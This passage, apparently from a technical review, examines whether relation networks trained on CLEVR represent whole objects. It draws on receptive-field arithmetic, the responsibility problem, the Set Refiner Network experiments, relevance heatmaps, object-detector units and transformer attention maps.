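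Changing the picture can reveal this trick, although it could not reveal the change of code. If another object covers half of the blue circle, the fractions add up to 1.5 instead of 2. If it covers half of the green circle instead, the total is $0.5\times1.5=0.75$. A network with a record for each circle would still count two. So accuracy can count as evidence when an object-based method and its rivals should give different answers on the test pictures, although a network trained on such pictures might have learned some other correction.

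### When does a state represent something?

Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any internal state of a network, while philosophers of cognitive science usually require more. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding) gives three criteria for testing whether a network has representations in the stricter sense. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

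Carrying information is the easiest criterion to satisfy. A state carries information about something if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about it. By this standard, the raw pixels of a CLEVR picture carry information about every visible object, without any training. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Use and usability* that signals from the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but in a form that takes much more processing to use. They add that a correlation doesn't determine what a state is about. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright strip next to a dark one, and their activity correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and an element of a texture.

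A stricter criterion is whether the network uses the information it represents. A cell may encode the position of a cube's left edge while $g$ ignores it, in which case the position doesn't affect the answer. Spelke found the same distinction in young infants, who notice when a contour is out of line with its neighbours but don't use alignment to decide which surfaces belong to one object. To find out whether a network uses some information, we have to intervene by changing it and check whether the output changes accordingly.

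Misrepresentation helps make a network's errors intelligible. Harding gives the example of a language model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher might suggest that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb, but this explanation makes sense only if some internal state can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. For objects, the equivalent would be a network that records two touching cubes as one. If its count is then exactly one too low, and the same state also leads to a wrong answer about the size of "the cube", the state is behaving like a mistaken record of an object.

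Yetman (2025) rejects this last criterion in *Representation in large language models*. He imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map. A driver who holds a perfect map the wrong way round reliably gets lost, though it is still a map. So a system can succeed with an inaccurate representation or fail with an accurate one, and on his view neither representation nor misrepresentation explains much unless we also know how the system uses the state.

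That is right as a point about definitions, but it weakens the case for looking at errors less than it seems to. In a trained network, $g$ and $f$ are fixed, so the map is always read the same way. If an experimenter changes one cell and nothing else, any change in the answer comes from that cell. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions. Misrepresentation is useful here mainly because it helps us predict which mistakes a network should make.

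Yetman also objects that Harding's criteria apply relative to a task, whereas a map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points in the city. Yetman therefore asks for information that the system can exploit and that helps cause robust behaviour concerning the thing represented, not just in one task. An object record should be general in the same way, so that a single record of a car helps with questions about its colour, its size and what is next to it.

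This is compatible with the idea that objects depend on the task. The task can determine whether the unit is a chair or a stack, but once the unit is the chair, the same representation of the chair should work for many questions about it.

### Rival readings

Even if a vector carries information about a red cube and the network uses that information, the vector might not represent the cube as an object. At least four other interpretations would fit many of the same results, and they tend to be true together because a real cube has a place, a surface and a kind. A test has to use cases where the interpretations would lead to different results.

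The vector may be a location code, which encodes "something at the upper left" regardless of what is there. This is partly true of a relation network by design, because the model attaches coordinates to every cell. Decoding a position from a cell is therefore not evidence of an object representation. A better test is to swap two objects and check whether the information about each one appears at its new location.

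It may also describe local texture. Greff and colleagues cite earlier findings that apparent object features in image classifiers are often only "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". CLEVR makes this hard to rule out because each solid has a single colour and material, so any fragment of a red rubber cube is enough to answer "red" or "rubber". A texture code should merge two touching cubes that share a colour and material, and split one object that is half red and half blue. A failure on the two-coloured object would be harder to interpret, though, because the network was not trained on any.

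A third possibility is a code that specifies the kind of object, such as "small red rubber cube", but not which one it is. Greff and colleagues note that a scheme with one vector per category can't represent two members of the same category. A network with this limitation could still answer most CLEVR questions correctly, since most scenes probably contain no look-alikes. High average accuracy therefore doesn't rule out such a code, and a test of individuation has to select scenes that contain look-alikes.

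Finally, the vector may carry a feature that is useful for the training questions and little else, like the fractions of circles above. In the CLEVR model, the question enters only at $g$, so a given picture yields the same cells for every question, but training can still fit those cells to the types of question in CLEVR. In a model that mixes words and image earlier, the vector could change from one question to the next and might encode only "this is the thing the question is about".

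One test for an object-like representation is to check whether a cell encodes a property that no training question needed, such as a cube's orientation. If the cell encodes orientation along with colour and size, it is less likely to hold only a narrow code specific to those questions. Failing to find orientation is weak evidence against an object representation, because such a representation can omit a property that wasn't needed to answer the training questions.

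## Do the cells of a relation network hold whole objects?

The cells of a relation network probably don't each hold one whole object. The layout of the convolutional layers makes this unlikely, and Huang and colleagues, who ran the most direct tests of the cells, concluded that a relation network splits objects across several of them. However, their tests have weaknesses, and they tested a network trained on Sort-of-CLEVR, not the CLEVR model behind the 2017 claim.

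### What one cell can see

The 31-pixel windows of the CLEVR model's cells build up over four layers. Each number in the first layer's output depends on a window 3 pixels wide and 3 pixels high, and neighbouring windows are 2 pixels apart. A number in the second layer draws on three neighbouring windows in each dimension, so its own window is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels wide. The spacing doubles with every layer, so the third layer's windows are 7 + 4 + 4 = 15 pixels wide and the fourth layer's are 15 + 8 + 8 = 31, with neighbours 16 pixels apart.

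On average, an object $w$ pixels wide overlaps $(w+30)/16$ of these final windows in each direction and fits completely inside $(32-w)/16$ of them. The average sizes that Arras and colleagues measured correspond to squares about 14 and 26 pixels wide, which gives the following numbers of cells:

| Solid | Width | Cells that see some of it | Cells that see all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
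| Large | 26 | 12.3 | 0.14 |

A small solid always fits inside at least one window, but a large one does so only about one time in seven. (Real solids aren't square, and cells at the border see less of the picture, so these figures are approximate.)

A cell could still represent a large cube that doesn't fit entirely in its window, because most of a cube is usually enough to work out its size and shape. It is harder to make only one cell represent the cube, because about eleven others also have at least part of it in their windows and would have to leave it out. The convolutional layers compute each cell without using the contents of the others, so each cell would need a rule such as "encode a solid only if its centre is within 8 pixels of the centre of this window".

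*Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* attributes the problem to the lack of an attention mechanism. The network has no information about which parts of a picture are objects, so it has to treat every grid position as an object.

### Passing an object from cell to cell

The rule is hard to satisfy at the boundary between two cells. Suppose a circle slides 16 pixels to the right on a plain background. Convolution guarantees that the right-hand cell ends up with the numbers the left-hand cell started with. Let $c(x)$ be the share of the circle that the left-hand cell encodes when the circle is at position $x$. If a cell always encoded either the whole circle or none of it, $c$ would have to switch from 1 to 0 somewhere along the way, with no values in between.

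Convolutional layers compute continuous functions, so a small enough change in the pixels produces only a small change in the output. A quantity that changes continuously from 1 to 0 passes through every value in between. So at some positions the left-hand cell encodes only part of the circle, and training can narrow this range of positions but can't eliminate it.

In *FSPool*, Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2019) described a more general difficulty that affects even networks without a grid. They called it the responsibility problem because each entry in a network's output list is responsible for one object and sometimes has to switch to another.

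Two identical green circles are enough to show it. Put them at opposite ends of a line 40 pixels long and rotate the line about its centre. At angle $\theta$ the circles are at

$$(20\cos\theta,\;20\sin\theta)\quad\text{and}\quad(-20\cos\theta,\;-20\sin\theta).$$

Suppose a network lists the two circles' positions correctly at every angle, and that at $\theta=0$ its first entry is $(20,0)$, the position of the circle on the right. As the line turns, the first entry must always match the position of one of the circles, which stay 40 pixels apart. If the output is continuous, the entry can't jump between them, so it must follow the circle it started with. After half a turn, the first entry is $(-20,0)$.

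But after half a turn the picture is identical to the one at the start, so the network must give the same output as it did then, with $(20,0)$ first. The two conclusions can't both be true, so a network that is right at every angle must swap its entries abruptly at some angle.

Huang and colleagues used this result to prove a theorem about pictures. Let $D$ be a continuous function that draws a picture from a set of $n$ objects, each described by $d$ numbers, where $n$ and $d$ are at least 2. If a function $h$ recovers the objects, in any order, from every such picture, then $h$ is discontinuous. This follows because, if $h$ were continuous, applying $D$ and then $h$ would continuously turn a set into a list, which Zhang and colleagues had shown to be impossible.

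The condition on $d$ matters because single numbers don't have this problem. A network can sort them from smallest to largest, and the sorted list changes smoothly even when two of them cross.

The theorem applies to CLEVR, where two solids of the same kind can trade places. It doesn't strictly apply to Sort-of-CLEVR, the dataset on which Huang and colleagues tested the relation network. Each of the six colours occurs exactly once there, so a network could always list the red object first, the blue one second, and so on. It would never have to swap two entries, however the shapes moved. A relation network can't do this because its entries correspond to places, not colours. If its cells fail on Sort-of-CLEVR, the sliding circle explains the failure better than the rotating pair does.

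### How much a jump matters

The theorem is about exact recovery by a continuous function, and a continuous function can be arbitrarily steep. In principle, a network could move its representation of a circle from one entry to another while the circle moves a hundredth of a pixel, so hardly any images would fall partway through the switch. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such steep functions.

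Zhang and colleagues trained networks to compress the corner points of a regular polygon into a short code and then list the points again. Only the polygon's rotation varied. With four corners, an ordinary network learned to make its output jump at certain angles, as the argument predicts. But it learned slowly and made large errors with up to eight corners, and with 16 or more it gave the same list for every input. A network that kept the order of the input points, and so didn't need to generate one, was almost perfect with up to 128 corners. Polygons are an unusually hard case, because every entry in the list has to change at once.

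Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2023), in *The Responsibility Problem in Neural Networks with Unordered Targets*, proved that any way of turning such sets into lists has uncountably many discontinuities. This may matter less in practice than it sounds. For example, sorting points from left to right causes a jump only when two points are exactly in line vertically. There are uncountably many such arrangements, but the chance that randomly placed points form one is zero. The main problem is arrangements in which two points are almost in line.

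*Audio synthesizer inversion in symmetric parameter spaces with approximately equivariant flow matching* (Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, reports a controlled test in which networks estimated the settings of a synthesizer's 4 to 32 oscillators from its sound. In the first version, every oscillator could play any frequency, so swapping two of them left the sound unchanged. In the second, each oscillator had its own frequency band. A network that simply predicted the settings did badly in the first version and very well in the second. Sorting the oscillators by frequency during training helped only partly. A generative model that treated the oscillators as interchangeable did best in the first version and badly in the second. Sort-of-CLEVR resembles the second version, since its colours identify the objects.

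Listing objects by location can't avoid the jumps, because no continuous order exists for points in two or more dimensions. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) confirmed this with tools from topology in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*. A reviewer of the paper by Huang and colleagues had asked whether listing by location would work, and pointed to MONet, a model that lists its objects in a fixed order and still separates them almost perfectly. Averaging a network's output over several orders can remove the jumps. With equal weights, five distinct points in a plane need all 120 orders to keep the result continuous, but with carefully chosen weights, eight orders are enough.

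But some orders do much less damage than others. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) compares orders by their covering number, which is the number of small regions needed to cover all the lists an order can produce. A larger number means a weaker guarantee that a network will do well on new data. For points in a square, with regions that allow an error of a quarter of the side in each coordinate, sorting from left to right needs at least 2,048 regions for 10 points and over two million for 20, while unordered sets need at most 286 and 1,771. An order that follows a Hilbert curve, a winding path that visits every part of the square, avoids the exponential growth. These are bounds, and real networks may do better. Still, the reviewer reasonably argued that a network can have a discontinuity in theory and few problems in practice.

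### The Set Refiner Network

Huang and colleagues proposed a remedy called the Set Refiner Network (SRN), which sits between the convolutional layers and the relation network. It starts with the usual cells and adjusts them until, taken together, they match a summary of the whole picture. For each picture, it works as follows:

1. The convolutional layers produce the cells, $S_0$.
2. A branch from the same layers produces a summary vector, $z$.
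3. A set encoder $H$ turns the current cells into a vector of the same length as $z$. It processes each cell separately, sorts the values of each feature across all the cells and takes a weighted sum of the sorted values. The result doesn't depend on the order of the cells.
4. The SRN measures the squared difference between this vector and $z$ and changes the cells slightly in the direction that reduces it:

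$$S_{t+1}=S_t-\alpha\,\nabla_{S_t}\lVert H(S_t)-z\rVert^2.$$

5. After 5 or 10 such steps, the relation network receives the adjusted cells in place of the originals.

This is the same kind of procedure that trains a network's weights, but here it changes the cells while the weights stay fixed. It runs again for every new picture. The weights still learn only from the answers to the questions, because the error signal passes back through all the steps.

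A small example shows how these steps can produce a jump. Suppose two cells each hold one number, $a$ and $b$, for how much of a circle they encode. Let $H$ return the larger number first, then the smaller, and let the summary be $z=(1,0)$, meaning that one cell has the whole circle and the other has none. If the cells start at $a=0.51$ and $b=0.49$, the larger number moves towards 1 and the smaller towards 0. With $\alpha=0.1$, the value that Huang and colleagues used, five steps give about 0.84 and 0.16. If the cells start at 0.49 and 0.51, they end at about 0.16 and 0.84. Changing the starting value of $a$ by 0.02 changes its final value by about 0.68, because sorting reverses the direction of the adjustment when $b$ overtakes $a$.

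The SRN's method comes largely from *Deep Set Prediction Networks* (2019), by the same researchers as *FSPool*. *Deep Set Prediction Networks* argues that the trouble comes from having an "output 1" and an "output 2" at all. Its method needs the true set of objects during training, while the SRN does not. One reviewer thought the two methods were otherwise very similar, and pointed out that the SRN's cells still come out in a fixed order, because they start in one and every step treats them alike. The SRN therefore makes the jumps easier to produce but doesn't remove the need for them.

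### Circles

The first experiment tested whether the SRN separates objects at all. Huang and colleagues generated 64,000 training pictures and 4,000 test pictures, each 64×64 pixels with up to ten circles of various sizes and colours. The networks had to turn each picture into a set of vectors and redraw it from them. A decoder drew a separate image from each vector before combining the images, which made it easy to see what each vector held.

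The baseline in this experiment divided the channels of the final feature map into groups and treated each group as one vector, rather than using a relation network's grid. Every vector could therefore draw on the whole picture.

The researchers counted a picture as correctly decomposed if the number of vectors that drew anything visible matched the number of circles. The middle column below shows what the baseline would score if it handled each circle independently, at its single-circle success rate of 45.1%.

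| Circles | Baseline | Baseline, if independent | With SRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.1% | 45.1% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 20.3% | 88.7% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 9.2% | 79.9% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 4.1% | 72.7% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 65.2% |

The baseline's scores are close to what we would expect if it failed on each circle independently. It had trouble with individual circles, and extra circles mostly gave it more chances to fail. That doesn't fit the rotating pair very well, because a picture with one circle has nothing to swap. It fits the sliding circle much better. When the researchers moved a circle from left to right, the baseline gradually shifted it from one vector to another, with both vectors drawing part of it on the way, whereas the SRN switched abruptly. So training had divided the baseline's work by location, even though each of its vectors could use information from the whole picture.

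The score can be wrong in both directions. A picture passes if one circle occupies two vectors while two other circles share one, although the researchers say they rarely saw this. But even a faint trace of a circle in a second vector makes a picture fail. Neither flaw seems large enough to explain a gap of 50 points.

The researchers also tried the method on CLEVR scenes. They compared the boxes around the true solids with the boxes around the shapes drawn from the vectors, dividing the area the boxes shared by the total area they covered. The average rose from 0.77 for the baseline to 0.83 with the SRN, a much smaller gain. The SRN's vectors often included the hidden parts of solids, as the coverage criterion requires.

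All these networks learned by reconstructing images. The results therefore show that the SRN can separate objects, but they don't show that learning from answers leads to the same separation.

### Questions and rotations

For Sort-of-CLEVR, Huang and colleagues did use a relation network that learned only from answers. They took a popular open-source version with 25 cells and trained it on 100,000 pictures, ten times as many as Santoro and colleagues had, because both networks memorised smaller sets. These are averages over five training runs:

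| Test | Relation network | With SRN |
|---|---|---|
| All relational questions | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Shape of the furthest object | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Shape of the closest object | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Number of objects with the same shape | 100% | 100% |
| Synthetic scenes, correct at all 720 rotations | 1.5% | 96.7% |
| Dataset-like scenes, correct at all 720 rotations | 61.3% | 93.2% |

The gain in accuracy comes mainly from questions about the furthest object. The gain is weak evidence that the network represents objects, because accuracy can improve for other reasons. According to the reviews, FiLM, a convolutional network that uses the question to rescale its feature maps, scored 96.1% on the same questions without any set of objects.

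The researchers also took a trained SRN and skipped its adjustment steps. Accuracy on questions about the furthest object fell from 96% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%, while accuracy on counting stayed at 100%. They took this as a sign that the steps are necessary for such questions, but the SRN's relation network had never received unadjusted cells in training, so it would probably have done badly whatever the steps contributed. A relation network trained without the steps reaches 91.4%.

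The rotation tests are more revealing. For the synthetic version, the researchers started with one easy arrangement of shapes, in which both networks confidently identified the shape furthest from the red one. They copied this arrangement to 200 positions and rotated each copy in 720 steps of half a degree. The shapes changed position but stayed upright, as in the training pictures. The correct answer never changed, and a copy counted as a success only if the network was right at all 720 steps.

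Requiring a correct answer at all 720 rotations is a very strict standard. If a network's errors were independent and it were right 99.4% of the time, it would be right on all 720 in only about 1.3% of scenes. The relation network's 1.5% is therefore compatible with excellent accuracy on individual views. The same calculation puts the SRN's accuracy on individual views at about 99.995%. The SRN would still make over a hundred times fewer errors, but the gap between 99.4% and 99.995% looks much smaller than the gap between 1.5% and 96.7%.

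The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. Two views half a degree apart are almost identical, so a network that fails at one will often fail at the next. If each failed scene had a single bad stretch of 10 degrees, or 20 views, the relation network would be right on about 97% of views. The paper reports neither the accuracy per view nor where the errors occurred. The positions would be especially useful, because if the network has trouble when an object moves from one cell to the next, errors should cluster where a shape lies between two cells and recur every 16 pixels.

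The 200 synthetic scenes are also all copies of one arrangement, which may happen to be difficult. The dataset-like version avoids this problem by using 1,000 new pictures in which the furthest shape is at least twice as far away as the next. Both networks answered over 99% of these correctly before rotation, but the relation network stayed correct through all the rotations on only 61.3%. I would put more weight on this result than on the 1.5%.

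Huang and colleagues checked whether the SRN's answers were steadier simply because it was a better network overall. They tested it early in training, when its accuracy on relational questions was 93.7%, below the 95.1% that the relation network eventually reached. It still passed 55% of the synthetic scenes and 84% of the dataset-like ones, so its steadiness doesn't just follow from its accuracy. This makes it more plausible that the cells are responsible, but an SRN also lets information from the whole picture reach every cell, which might make its answers steadier even if it didn't separate the objects.

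Another experiment fits the theorem more closely. The researchers added the SRN to C-SWM, a model that predicts what will happen in a video game and can't tell identical objects apart. In *Space Invaders*, which has several identical objects, the share of ten-step predictions that picked out the correct outcome rose from 28.7% to 39.5% with five object vectors. In *Pong*, it rose only from 16.9% to 19.8%. But the SRN made no difference in *Space Invaders* with three vectors and one-step predictions, so the pattern isn't consistent.

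### Turning cells back into pictures

None of these scores shows what a relation network's cells contain. To find out, Huang and colleagues froze the trained convolutional layers, replaced the relation network with a picture decoder, and then trained the decoder. It drew an image from each cell separately, using the same weights for every cell, and combined the images. They let it memorise 10,000 pictures because they were testing what information the cells could supply, not how well the decoder would generalise.

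After 50 rounds of training, the squared error was 5,000 for the relation network's cells and 773 for the SRN's. The pictures decoded from the relation network's cells often contained objects that weren't in the scene. For example, a scene with one blue shape might be reconstructed with two or three. The researchers inferred that the relation network had split objects across several cells, so the decoder, which processed one cell at a time, had no way to determine which cell should produce the shape.

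That is a reasonable inference, but the decoder can also cause a bad picture. The main concern is position, because the paper does not specify whether the decoder received the coordinates that a relation network attaches to each cell. Without them, its input would often have indicated that a cell contained a blue square but not where to draw it. The SRN's cells could have had an advantage here, because the adjustment steps can add information about position from the summary of the whole picture.

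Extra shapes could also mean two different things. Three cells might each hold a third of a blue square, in which case no cell holds a whole object. Or each might hold a complete description of the same square, which the decoder then draws three times. The table of window sizes shows that such copies are quite possible for small shapes, which fit entirely inside one window and sometimes inside two or four. Both arrangements contradict the idea of one cell per object, but copies would be much closer to what Santoro and colleagues claimed. A relation network has little need to avoid copies, since it can use the coordinates to identify neighbouring cells that describe the same object.

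It would also help to know how well the decoder does with untrained convolutional layers. The error of 5,000 shows that the relation network's cells are harder to decode than the SRN's, but not whether learning from answers made them more object-like than they were before training.

### From Sort-of-CLEVR back to CLEVR

Later research has developed the theory of the responsibility problem more than it has re-examined the relation network, so most of the direct evidence about the cells comes from one group and one simple dataset. There are reasons to expect the CLEVR model to behave similarly. Its layers have the same kernels and strides, so its windows have the same size and spacing. CLEVR also has objects that look alike and objects that hide one another, which should make them harder to separate.

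One difference, though, is that Santoro and colleagues shifted each training picture by up to 4 pixels at random and rotated it slightly. This would have given their network practice with solids at different positions relative to the grid, and might have made its answers steadier than those of the network Huang and colleagues tested.

After examining the CLEVR model's mistakes, Santoro and colleagues suspected that it failed mainly when objects were largely hidden or when a question depended on precise positions. Cells that hold fragments of objects would lead to both kinds of mistake, but so would cells that hold whole objects and describe them imprecisely. People also found many of the same questions hard.

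A result from *FSPool* weakens the theoretical case that the CLEVR model's cells hold whole objects. Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on the version of CLEVR that replaces pictures with tables. A well-tuned relation network scored 98.98%, and a simpler network that processed each object separately and added up the results, without comparing pairs, scored 99.05%. If a network can answer CLEVR's questions as well without comparing pairs, then comparing pairs may do little to make the cells hold whole objects.

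## What do heatmaps and attention maps reveal?

A heatmap colours each pixel of a picture according to how much it contributed to a network's answer. Heatmaps show that a relation network trained on CLEVR takes most of its evidence from the right objects, but they can't show whether the network groups that evidence into objects.

### From an answer back to the pixels

The simplest heatmap uses the gradient, which is how fast the score for an answer changes as each input number changes. For example, a unit that computes $f=2x_1-x_2$ outputs 5 when $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, and its gradient is $(2,-1)$. The gradient would be the same if $x_1$ were 0 and contributed nothing, so it measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

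Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the unit's output as its relevance $R$ and give each input a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i=\frac{x_iw_i}{\sum_h x_hw_h}\,R.$$

Here the inputs contributed 6 and −1, so they receive $\tfrac{6}{5}\times5=6$ and $-\tfrac{1}{5}\times5=-1$, which add up to 5. In a deep network, each unit adds up the relevance it receives from the layer above and divides it among its own inputs, all the way down to the pixels. The total stays the same in every layer:

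$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(\text{cells})}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(\text{pixels})}.$$

Many different heatmaps can satisfy this conservation rule. For example, another version of LRP ignores negative contributions, so the first input receives 5 and the second 0, which also add up to 5. Bach and colleagues point out that a map can obey the rule and still be meaningless.

### CLEVR-XAI

Arras, Osman and Samek used a relation network to check heatmaps against known answers. They generated 10,000 new CLEVR-style pictures and masks marking the pixels of the objects each question concerns. In 39,761 simple questions, the mask contains one object, such as the only tiny cyan sphere. Another 100,000 questions include comparisons, counts and spatial relations. The network correctly answered 93.3% of the original CLEVR test questions and 98.2% of the simple ones.

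The benchmark has two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of total relevance that falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask. A map with equal relevance everywhere would have a mass accuracy of about 0.01 for an average small object and about 0.04 for an average large one.

These are the mean scores on correctly answered simple questions:

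| Method | How it works | Mass, target | Rank, target | Mass, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | Shares out relevance layer by layer | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | LRP with positive contributions only, in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients as the picture fades in from a blank one | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages gradients over noisy copies | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
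| VarGrad | Takes the variance of those gradients | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Guided Backprop | Drops negative values while computing gradients | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Gradient | Measures sensitivity to each pixel | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
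| Deconvnet | Like Guided Backprop, but ignores which units were active | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the final feature map's channels by their average gradient | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

LRP assigns 85% of the relevance to the object the question is about, 11% to other objects and 4% to the background. On complex questions other than counting questions, it assigns 82% to the objects the question singles out and 91% to all the objects that any step of the solution selects.

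These figures depend on the assumption that the network relies on what the masks cover, because Arras and colleagues rank the methods by how well they agree with the masks. If the network relied on something else, the most accurate method would score badly. They checked the assumption with questions about colour, which a network can answer only from the object itself. LRP scored 0.87 on those, about the same as on the others, so the assumption seems reasonable. The 0.85 is somewhat generous, though, because they chose each method's settings to maximise its score on the simple questions.

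But a network that gets 98.2% of these questions right has to use the target's pixels anyway. The heatmaps could be more informative about how much it uses the other objects, but the methods disagree. Integrated Gradients assigns those objects 26% of the relevance, and LRP assigns them 11%. Integrated Gradients also assigns the background almost none, partly because it multiplies each gradient by the difference between the picture and a blank one. The best-scoring blank was a uniform grey, presumably close to the colour of CLEVR's floor. With a black blank, the mass accuracy on the target fell from 0.71 to 0.27.

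More importantly, the heatmap covers pixels, while the 2017 claim is about cells. LRP passes relevance through the cells to reach the pixels, but the heatmap doesn't show how that relevance was divided among the cells. A sphere's pixels can be highlighted in the same way whether one cell encodes the whole sphere or four cells each encode a piece. A network that counts circles by adding up fractions of their area would also produce a heatmap that lies entirely on the circles. Stopping LRP at the cells and counting how many share the relevance would be a more direct test, although it would measure how much the network uses each cell rather than what the cell represents.

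### Units that respond to objects

Researchers can also look inside a network for single units that respond to one kind of thing. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) did this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, using a convolutional network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. As in the relation network's training, the labels never identified an object.

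For each unit, the researchers collected the 60 pictures that activated it most and highlighted the region responsible. They then asked online workers to name the common theme and mark the pictures that didn't fit. The researchers analysed the units with a precision above 75%, meaning that more than 75% of their pictures fit the theme. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, while 115 did not detect objects.

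The number of units per kind of object correlated at only 0.54 with how common the object was, but at 0.84 with how often it was the most informative object for identifying a scene. This supports the 2017 claim's underlying idea that training on a task can produce detectors for the objects that help with it.

Zhou and colleagues also covered small parts of the pictures to find which regions each unit depended on. In the last stage, these regions were about 72 pixels wide, although the architecture allowed 195. If the CLEVR model's cells also depend mainly on the middle of their 31-pixel windows, they are even less likely to take in a whole large solid.

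Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, objected that the 60 pictures that activate a unit most reveal little about how it responds to the rest. They examined AlexNet, a network trained to name the object in a photograph. For one unit, 59 of the top 60 pictures showed Monarch butterflies, but these were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset. Another 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

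At the threshold that best separated Monarchs from everything else, over 99% of the pictures that activated the unit showed something else. This is weak evidence against the unit because Monarchs were so rare. Even if a unit responded to every Monarch and to just 1% of the other 720,000 pictures, about 85% of the pictures that activated it would not show a Monarch. The Monarchs it missed are a better reason to doubt that the unit is a detector. Gale and colleagues also looked at the best "bus" units in three other networks, two of them trained on scenes, and none reached 75% precision.

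Even a perfect lamp unit would represent a kind of object rather than an individual one.

### Keys and locks

Later work at DeepMind replaced the relation network's function $g$ with attention, the operation that vision transformers use. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, again treated each cell of a feature map as an entity. Cell $i$ receives

$$a_i=\sum_j w_{ij}v_j,$$

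where $v_j$ is a vector computed from cell $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the attention weight. Unlike the output of $g$, these weights are easy to draw as arrows between parts of a picture.

The researchers trained agents on Box-World, a game in a room of 12×12 pixels. The agent picks up a coloured key and uses it to open a box with a matching lock. The box contains another key, and opening the right sequence of boxes leads to a gem. An agent with attention solved over 98% of levels, while agents with only convolutional and fully connected layers solved under 75%.

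In one set of attention weights, most of each key's weight went to the locks it could open, and in another, most went to the agent. The first pattern might only reflect matching colours, so the researchers repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes in place of colours, and the keys' weight still went to their locks. The agent also solved 97% of levels that required a key-lock combination it had never needed in training, compared with 13% for the version without attention. This is good evidence that it had learned a general relation between keys and locks.

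The Box-World attention maps are much weaker evidence about objects, because the task hardly requires the agent to group anything. A key is one pixel and a box is two, so either fits within a single cell's 3×3-pixel window. The researchers also chose which cells to examine by looking up where the objects were. *Relational-Grid-World* (2020), a follow-up with a similar agent, shows strong attention to the free key in one example and predicts that attention to empty squares will vanish as training continues.

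### Outlines in self-supervised transformers

Attention maps from vision transformers are more striking. Besides a vector for each patch, these networks usually have one that summarises the whole image. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced DINO and mapped the last layer's attention weights from this summary vector to each patch. The maps traced the outlines of animals and other objects, although training had used no labels. The researchers reported that information about object outlines was less clear in transformers trained with labels and in convolutional networks.

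*Teaching Matters* (2022) compared attention maps with masks of the true objects, keeping the patches that received 60% of the attention. Three other self-supervised methods (MoCo, MAE and BEiT) did about as well as DINO. In transformers trained on class labels or captions, the later layers did much worse, but the early and middle layers came closer to the self-supervised methods. *ViTAMINS* (2026) likewise found that all the self-supervised models it compared separated the foreground from the background.

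Separating foreground from background is easier than telling objects apart. According to *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021), DINO's attention highlights the foreground object even when the query patch is in the background. If attention linked patches that belong to the same thing, a background patch should attend mostly to other background patches. The maps therefore seem to show what stands out in a picture more than which patches belong together.

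Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, argue that the summary vector is poorly suited to locating objects because it is trained to represent the whole image. They instead compared the patches with one another, using the vectors from which the network computes attention. Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. Four of the 12 heads in DINO's final layer did not pick out objects well, while many in layers 8 to 10 did. Using only the heads that picked out objects well, they improved an existing method for locating objects by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points. But their maps still only separate foreground from background, so two dogs side by side may appear as a single bright region.

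### Does the map depend on the network?

An outline in a heatmap can also come from the picture itself. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, which involves no trained network, produces images much like some heatmaps. They proposed two tests. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, and checks whether the heatmap changes. The second compares the heatmap with one from a network trained on shuffled labels.

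The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values changed quickly, but the shape of a bird could still be seen, partly because the method multiplies by the input, so the image remains visible regardless of the gradient.

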